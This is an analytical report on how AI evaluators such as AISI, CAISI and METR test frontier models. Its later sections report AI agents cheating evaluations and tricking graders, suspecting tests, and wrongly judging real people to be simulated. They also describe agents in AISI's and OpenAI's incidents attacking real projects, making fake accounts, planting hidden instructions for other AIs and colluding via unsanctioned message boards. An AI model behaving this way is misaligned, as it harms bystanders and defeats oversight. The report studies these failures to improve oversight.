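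Inspect's users include METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs public benchmarks. This gives AISI some influence over how others test models, even models it cannot access. But shared software does not guarantee a fair comparison, because two teams using Inspect can still give a model different tools, budgets or instructions. These choices can change a model's score by more than the gap between two models.

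### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts.

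AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. The model got in every time. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, got in on all 11 runs that finished, and a twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

| Reported | Model | Cyber range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
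| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Both the models and the ranges changed between April and December, so these rows are not directly comparable. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference. The cleanest comparison is between two OpenAI models on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, always succeeded.

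The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), like many other reports, led with the quickest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what one attempt would need. The quickest run still matters because an attacker could start 12 attempts at once for about $2,000 in total and use whichever succeeded first.

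AISI also found the models using methods it had not seen on its earlier ranges. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the network's defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is important evidence because a model that only repeated known techniques would mainly threaten networks that had neglected known defenses.

AISI has had trouble forecasting this progress. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Capabilities would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said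 of Zero Energy that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### What a few runs can prove

A model given identical instructions can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because chance plays a part in the text it produces. Testers therefore run the model on the same task repeatedly. But long cyber tasks take many hours and millions of tokens, so testers often stop at around ten runs.

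Suppose a model fails ten independent runs out of ten. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. By the usual convention, statisticians treat a value of *p* as implausible if it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which

(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.26.

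A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of about one in four, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. A busy reader might take the score of zero to mean that the model cannot do the task, which is a much stronger claim.

Low success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. A model that gets in 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row, so testers would probably record no successes. But an attacker who made 59 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, testers would need 299 runs without a success. If each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median success, the test would cost about $50,000 for one model on one range. AISI could afford this occasionally but could hardly do it for every question about every model.

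A developer can respond to this uncertainty with caution. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its early results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. That wording is sensible, because a handful of failed runs would not have ruled it out either.

The same calculation gives a firmer answer for successes. If a model succeeds in 12 runs out of 12, its true success rate is at least 78%, again with 95% confidence. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the figure is 76%, so luck is not a reasonable explanation for either result.

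Middling scores are the hardest to interpret. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten on The Last Ones are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The newer version succeeded six times in ten, but if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gain at least that large nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The average number of steps completed also helps, because it includes progress made in failed runs.

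All of these figures describe one model on one network. Running GPT-6.2 Astra another hundred times on Zero Energy would measure its success rate there more precisely but reveal almost nothing about how it would do on another company's network. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report from early 2026, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider class of questions they are supposed to represent. Officials usually want the second figure, which is less certain because a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder. The report recommends statistical models that estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. These methods need many tasks, and a cyber range that takes five months to build counts as only one.

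### The conditions behind the result

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not show how the models perform with those safeguards on. OpenAI tests the safeguards separately, and reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker whose request fails can still reword it and ask again. OpenAI also offers a smaller group of approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses less often, and the Zero Energy result is probably a better guide to what those users could do than to what the public could.

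The network's automated protection was running, but no security team was watching for intruders or shutting them out. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped notice, and there is some evidence that they might have struggled to. The security company Irregular ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which included a measure of evasion, meaning the ability to avoid detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives it an evasion score of 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although the newer model was much better at breaking in.

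A misconfigured router in the range also helped the models by letting them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. They still had no passwords, but in effect they started like an intruder who already has a foothold. Real attackers often get that far by tricking an employee, so the result is still relevant, but it is much weaker evidence about the first break-in than about what happens afterward. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

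Other conditions were less obvious. Some built-in Windows protections were off because they did not work well in a simulated network, including one that isolates stored login secrets. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. On the other hand, the network was small and had no cloud services, employees or neglected old machines, all of which give real attackers more ways in. The models also had no internet access and no human expert to help them.

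AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' abilities, since a better setup or a bigger budget could only reveal more. But 12 out of 12 is not a minimum success rate for attacks on real companies, because a model that always succeeds on an undefended simulation could do much worse against a network with a good security team.

Nobody has set a common standard for how much protection makes a target "hardened", so reports that use the word can seem to conflict. AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network and considers that its result there supports OpenAI's Critical rating, which refers to hardened targets. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true, because the two organizations used different targets. An official who received only one report could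 misjudge how close the danger was.

### Comparing models with people

A success rate means more to an official who knows how well a person would do on the same task. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. This estimate gives a sense of the task's scale, but hiring experts and timing them would give a firmer comparison. Few testers do this for long tasks, because skilled people are expensive and a fair comparison needs several of them.

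Without a human baseline, people tend to use whatever number is available. Some coverage of Zero Energy compared the model's five hours with the five months it took to build the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building one. Neither figure shows how long a team of human attackers would have needed.

AISI also did not measure how much the OpenAI models could help a human attacker. For biological and chemical weapons, this is usually a more urgent question than what a model can do alone, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. Uplift studies measure this help by randomly assigning volunteers to do a task with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Any improvement in the second group over the first is the model's uplift.

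OpenAI ran an early study of this kind, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students, and asked them to work out on paper the steps to create a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

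Each comparison involved only about 25 people on either side, and groups of that size can miss an effect that matters, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 gave no help. If 10% of people could complete a laboratory task with the internet alone and 20% could with a model as well, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Very few studies of hands-on laboratory work could recruit and supervise 400 volunteers, so "no significant uplift" often means that the study was too small to show whether the model helped.

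The choice of volunteers also affects the result. Novices may make no progress even with good advice, experts may not need any, and the people governments worry about could fall somewhere in between. Researchers also have to decide whether to train the volunteers in using the model, whether to leave its safeguards on, and whether to accept a written plan in place of practical work. These choices can change the result substantially. The developer may well have replaced the model by the time researchers have recruited volunteers, run a careful study for weeks and published it.

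CAISI's draft guidance on uplift studies could help most by making studies comparable. At present, an official with two conflicting results may be unable to tell whether the models differed or the studies did. This would be much easier if studies followed common practices for using control groups, choosing the main outcome in advance and reporting uncertainty. The studies would still be expensive and slow, so institutes will probably keep using automated tests for most models and save uplift studies for those with worrying scores.

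### The developer's comments and publication

Letting the developer comment on a draft is a useful check. The developer may know that the testers had an outdated version of the model, or that a setting was limiting its performance. It may also spot details that would help an attacker. But it may press for gentler wording, so the institute should keep the final decision on what to publish. If the two still disagree about what a result means, publishing both explanations serves readers better than a compromise that hides the dispute.

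OpenAI did not publicly dispute the Zero Energy result. It told the Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version and that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help. OpenAI published its report on the model, with the Critical rating, on 17 November, four days after AISI's testing ended. AISI published two weeks later, so anyone deciding whether to trust the rating before then had no public evidence from the institute.

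### Models that cheat

Even a careful test gives a misleading result if the model passes without using the skill being tested. CAISI's researchers have found models doing this in evaluations of AI agents. Some looked up solutions to cyber exercises online. Others took advantage of gaps in the automatic scoring, for example by crashing a server instead of exploiting the particular flaw the exercise was about.

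This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Developers train models to complete tasks, and the scoring software counts a shortcut as a completed task if it passes the software's checks. Some cases look more deliberate. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* reports that an OpenAI research model used fake notes to try to trick the AI systems grading it (Kovacs, 2026).

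Testers can reduce cheating by cutting off the model's internet access, stating clearly which methods are allowed, and checking how the model reached its answer. That check requires reading transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. A single run on Zero Energy can use more than 70 million tokens, far more than anyone could read. Testers therefore increasingly need other AI models to search the transcripts for suspicious passages, though these models also make mistakes.

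What counts as cheating is not always obvious. The designers of Zero Energy had not intended the router error as a way in, but real networks often contain configuration mistakes that attackers exploit. AISI counted the runs as successes and disclosed the error, which seems right for a test of whether a model can break in.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Unrealistic data or odd responses from a simulated tool can reveal that a scenario is a test. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI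 has seen similar awareness in its own models.

The 96% figure means that testers cannot easily rule out that Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it suspected a test. To judge how serious the problem is, they would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so nearly all the time there too, its suspicion does not help it tell tests from real use, and its behavior in tests may still be a fair guide. A model that suspected a test in 96% of tests but only 2% of real tasks would be much more worrying, because it could behave well in tests and differently in real use.

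A model's suspicion that its situation is simulated can make it behave worse as well as better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the conditions of the AISI exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less pronounced behavior.

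The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation is not real. This is good advice, because a model that can wrongly conclude that real people are simulated may do the same after release and harm them.

Testers rely heavily on a model's written reasoning to detect such suspicion, and this evidence may be getting worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If models stop writing down their suspicions, the 96% figure could fall without the problem shrinking.

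### Why findings about capability are firmer

AISI can be confident that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a network like Zero Energy, because it watched the model do so 12 times. A model cannot recover the right hash by pretending to be capable. Once testers have ruled out cheating, a success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, and it doesn't matter much whether the model knew it was being tested.

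Failure is less conclusive because of the limited budgets and small numbers of runs already described. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can make a failure more informative by giving the model better tools, more tokens or some additional training. If skilled people spend months trying to draw out an ability and find nothing, a criminal is less likely to find it soon afterwards.

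Alignment is harder to test than capability because a reassuring finding is a claim about what a model will not do across a huge range of untested situations. One serious failure is strong evidence of a problem, but good behavior only weakly suggests that there is none, particularly if the model detected signs of a test. Extra effort also helps less than it does in capability testing, because elaborate scenarios can look artificial and reveal the test.

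Small samples are also a bigger problem when testing for rare but serious behavior. A company might tolerate a model that fails one coding task in a hundred, but not one that attacks a bystander once in every 10,000 tasks, because customers may give it millions of tasks. To show with 95% confidence that such attacks were rarer than one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an attack. Those runs would also have to resemble real use closely enough for the model to behave as it would with customers.

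Developers have responded by combining several kinds of evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview drew on experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and tests of whether the model could keep secrets or reason without writing its thoughts down. Those tests measure capability, but they also bear on safety, because people have less need to trust a model's intentions if it can't hide a plan. This is probably the most solid kind of safety argument available now, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, and an outside institute can check much of it only if the developer shares its training records.

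## What makes the findings credible

Hardly anyone who reads an institute's report can repeat the test behind it. Besides the test itself, readers therefore have to judge whether the testers are competent, who pays them, who can stop them from publishing, and what they do when one of their tests goes wrong.

### Staff and pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) employs its own testers. Without them, the government would have to accept a developer's interpretation of a transcript or hire a contractor that probably also works for developers. According to its progress reports, AISI hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had a technical team of more than 30 in May 2024. The team had grown to more than 100 by mid-2026. Its recruits include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

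The civil service normally pays by grade and fills jobs by open competition, which is slow. In 2024 AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission allows time-limited exceptions to open competition, and its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field where the service "simply struggles to recruit". AISI has used these exceptions for important posts, including its Head of Testing, listed as a 24-month temporary appointment in the Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025).

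Hiring outside open competition invites suspicions of favoritism, although the Commission publishes the appointments every six months. The time limit is probably a bigger concern. Someone on a two-year contract brings recent knowledge of how developers work but will soon need another job, and the developers whose models AISI tests are among the most likely employers.

AISI pays well by civil service standards. A 2025 advert for a research scientist, reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, offered up to £145,000, of which £68,770 was base salary and the rest a "technical talent allowance". When AISI advertised for a director in June 2026, the range started at £100,000, so a senior researcher could earn more than the director. The leading developers often pay several times as much, including shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still credit AISI with attracting top technical people.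 Taking a large pay cut to work there is mild evidence of commitment to the job, but it does little to predict where the person will go next.

### Conflicts of interest

Taxpayers fund AISI's tests, and developers pay no fee. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest in auditing, where a client can replace an auditor who finds too much. But AISI has other ties to the companies. Anthropic is one of the backers of the Alignment Project, AISI's grant program for research on making AI behave as intended, which had £27 million by February 2026. AISI has also worked with Anthropic on research into poisoned training data, and it has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

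Much of this work would be difficult without the companies, but collaborating with them means that one AISI team may be judging a company's model while another is writing a paper with the company's staff. It would help to keep those teams separate and to list current partnerships in every evaluation report, which would take almost no effort.

British civil servants must declare interests that could conflict with their work. For up to two years after leaving, they may need approval for a new job, which can come with a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. In the United States, it is a crime for a federal employee to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests. These rules cover the whole government, so an outsider can't learn from them whether the person testing a model still owns shares in the company that made it or has applied for a job there.

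A dispute over what conflict-of-interest rules should allow arose in September 2026, when Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The letter makes no complaint about AISI, but one of its questions applies equally there: when is a conflict too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions?

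### Openness about methods

AISI has published a good deal of its testing software besides Inspect. Transect, for example, helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. Other researchers can use these tools to look for mistakes in AISI's methods.

The publications that make AISI's own results look less certain are more persuasive, because an institute that mainly wanted to look authoritative would have had little reason to release them. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that raising the limit on computing power changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to be moving. In April it reported that a sandboxed agent could name AISI and infer the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures.

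Open code does not let outsiders repeat the most important tests. Anyone can run Inspect on a public model, but almost nobody else can test an unreleased OpenAI model with its safeguards off. AISI's access depends on developers' goodwill, and it makes the findings both valuable and hard to check. Access also does not guarantee a useful result, a concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Testers can still ask the wrong question or give the model too little time.

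### Ties to the security services

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. A university laboratory can test whether a model can explain how to make a toxin, but it usually cannot find out which groups are trying to make one or which step is stopping them. In its research scientist advert, AISI required security clearance and a willingness to undergo deeper vetting. Its staff also work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps defend British networks.

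The clearance in that advert required at least two years' residence in the UK, which rules out some strong foreign candidates. Secrecy also makes findings harder to challenge. If AISI withholds a result for security reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether those reasons were good. GCHQ also takes part in offensive cyber operations, so it may have its own uses for what AISI learns about a model's hacking skills. None of this is evidence that security officials have distorted AISI's findings, but a skeptic would be right to give more weight to results that others can check.

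### Who decides what to publish

In February 2024, AISI said it would publish selected evaluation results and withhold proprietary or sensitive material, which leaves it a lot of discretion. It had tested more than 30 models by spring 2026, but the titles and summaries on its blog up to late October name only about a dozen. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished results are uninteresting, dangerous or embarrassing to someone.

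The British government's published agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not settle whether a developer can veto a report. In practice, a developer can usually delay one by postponing the model's launch, because AISI can hardly publish an evaluation of a model that has not been announced.

AISI's record suggests that developers do not have a general veto over what it publishes. On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Four days earlier, Politico had reported that the White House wanted new American models withheld from AISI, so AISI had reason to avoid annoying an American developer.

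Private evaluators can face tighter control. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. It added that the other reports on its website were not subject to this requirement. Readers can allow for a restriction they know about, so AISI should publish a similar note with each evaluation, stating who saw the draft and what they could change.

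Ministers could also interfere, and AISI has no statute to protect it from them. By contrast, British rules for official statistics generally let ministers see the figures no more than 24 hours before publication, and professional statisticians decide what the release contains. An advert for a strategy lead at AISI describes the work as "directly supporting ministers" and helping to ensure that AISI has political backing. Good advisers need to be close to ministers, but someone whose job is to maintain political support has a reason to worry about an inconvenient report. CAISI is at least as exposed to political interference. The White House has reportedly asked CAISI staff to report to it informally, and critics accuse CAISI of national bias in its evaluations of Chinese models.

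### A company helps write the government's test

CAISI has a much smaller budget than AISI and has turned for help to Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests for AI developers. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first benchmark from a research agreement it signed with the US institute in February 2025.

The government chose chemistry as the subject of the DualChem benchmark, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem asks about procedures that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models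 that recognized a possible harmful use still answered in most cases. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find that pattern.

A high score on DualChem is mixed news, because the same knowledge helps both a legitimate chemist and a poisoner. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get. But the benchmark only scores models' answers, so it cannot replace an uplift study.

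The partnership gives CAISI a test that it might have struggled to build alone. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes Scale's independence more important. Scale does business with AI developers, and in June 2025, four months after signing the agreement, it sold a 49% stake to Meta, which trains the kind of models DualChem tests. There is no evidence that these ties affected the benchmark, but outsiders who cannot see the questions have no good way to rule it out.

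Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. That division of labor is sound as long as CAISI has enough staff to check the results Scale sends it. CAISI could write some of the private questions itself, keep them from Scale, and rerun a sample of the company's tests.

### AISI's own failure

The hardest test of AISI's credibility came when the Mythos 5 exercise went wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs using seven models. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They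 stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI eventually counted 19 actions outside the task across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to get its code approved, sent harmful files to real people, and planted hidden instructions for other AI tools to find. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left. The activity started on 25 July, three days before AISI noticed it.

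AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. SC Media identified one of these people as Sinan Can Demir, who warned the maintainer of the myNetwork project that the code contained malware. The agent then used another fake account to try to discredit him. AISI had named neither Demir nor the project, which may have protected their privacy but made its findings harder for outsiders to check.

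The report discloses AISI's own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the task. Agents also misbehaved when the instructions were adequate, so the faulty prompt was only part of the cause. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI did not monitor the runs in real time, and it conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

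This last admission is the most damaging, because AISI had been warned. It had published its finding about cheating on 21 July, four days before the trouble began. OpenAI had also disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, writes in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that AISI ran its test a week after that disclosure. He suspects that AISI's main regret is not having changed its practice at once.

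AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) that it had, as promised, tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during runs, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The NCSC supported the work. AISI resumed most evaluation activity that week, about two months after the incident, though some security work remained.

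The pause did not cover all testing, since AISI evaluated GPT-6 Astra in early September. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, the model had no internet access, which suggests that the new controls had changed how AISI runs tests. The rest of the evidence for the reforms comes from AISI itself. In August it said it intended METR to carry out an independent review, but no findings appear to have been published by early December. AISI should make sure the findings are published, because it would be unlikely to accept a developer's word alone that a similar problem was fixed.

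### Did disclosure raise or lower trust?

Martin praised AISI for taking responsibility and for making firmer commitments than OpenAI or Anthropic had after their own incidents, but called the old way of testing "indefensible". Martin also quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technical chief, who warned that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough. Whitehouse did not single out AISI, but AISI had detected this incident after the fact.

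Others were less impressed. The software developer Simon Willison began with "It happened again" and wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*). The security expert Bruce Schneier treated the case as another example of what he calls "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*).

The disclosure gave readers good reason to trust AISI's controls less and its honesty more. The honesty probably matters more in the long run, because an institute can repair its controls in a couple of months, but one caught hiding an incident would struggle to get anyone to believe its next report. AISI also kept its most important supporters. The Treasury promised it more money in October, and developers kept sharing models. In a letter written a month after the disclosure, Onwurah questioned the minister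 about OpenAI's incident but not AISI's. That could reflect confidence in AISI or too little attention from Parliament.

No published survey appears to measure how far officials, experts or the public trust AISI or CAISI, so claims about their reputation rest on reactions like these. The nearest evidence is a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 88% of UK respondents thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. AISI does not have that power, and the survey did not ask whether people trusted the institute.

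### What private evaluators can do

METR is the best-known evaluator outside government. It relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It doesn't answer to a minister, so it can criticize a government as readily as a company. It can also review AISI independently.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what a small private team can do once a developer gives it access. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the agents' behavior and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The commentator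 Zvi Mowshowitz found METR's account far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which had disappointed him (thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*).

METR has no special right to classified intelligence, and it can't brief ministers as one of their own officials. It may also be easier to attack. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes it lost no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A non-profit that holds developers' secrets is an attractive target for spies, and METR lacks the close support that AISI gets from the NCSC.

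Private evaluators have testing accidents too. In October 2026, two months after AISI's disclosure, agents in an outside evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents reached no private data. AISI had published its lessons partly so that other evaluators could learn from them, but this case suggests that publication alone was not enough to prevent further accidents.

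Anthropic and OpenAI are now expanding their work with outside evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the field's science and its independence, and *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Like AISI, a private evaluator may depend on a developer to invite it back, but AISI keeps its budget if a developer stops cooperating.

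### A clearinghouse for auditors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a new federal clearinghouse to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit private auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and act as a neutral go-between by deciding which firm audited which developer. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

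One memo argues for private audits partly on the expectation that federal agencies will become less independent. It cites the Supreme Court decisions in *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerns the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The memo overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on tests by companies or vendors they select, because CAISI and AISI also test models and developers do not pay them for it. But the two institutes are too small to audit everything, so it still matters who picks the private auditors.

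Good experimental evidence supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. AI audits would be harder to check this way because there is no agreed measurement of a model's safety that a second team could repeat, as it could with smoke from a chimney.

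The fees are a weak point of the American proposal. If paying them is optional, a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, unless customers, insurers or the government insist on an audit. The clearinghouse would also need federal oversight, which would expose it to some of the political pressure it is meant to avoid. And it would compete with CAISI for the few people who can do this work.

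There are already many proposals for third-party AI assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company could pass a narrow audit and present the certificate as proof that its product was safe in general.

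Existing bodies could take on some of the clearinghouse's work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for British testing firms and that the UK's national accreditation body certify those that meet them. NIST already accredits laboratories in other fields and could do the same for AI auditors. Using existing bodies would save time and money, but developers could still choose the most lenient accredited firm unless someone else assigned the auditors. Assigning auditors is the part of the proposal with the best evidence.

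## The US evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to stay ahead of China's, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Between September 2025 and September 2026 it published at least six, one jointly with AISI. The models were all open-weight or about to be, so outsiders with enough computing power can check some of the results by rerunning the public benchmarks.

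### DeepSeek, September 2025

The first evaluation covered three models from DeepSeek, the company whose cheap R1 model had unsettled American investors in January 2025. CAISI compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built with universities and other federal agencies.

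According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The DeepSeek models did even worse on security. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also echoed four times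 as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Ticong (2025) relayed the security findings and Lutnick's warning in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

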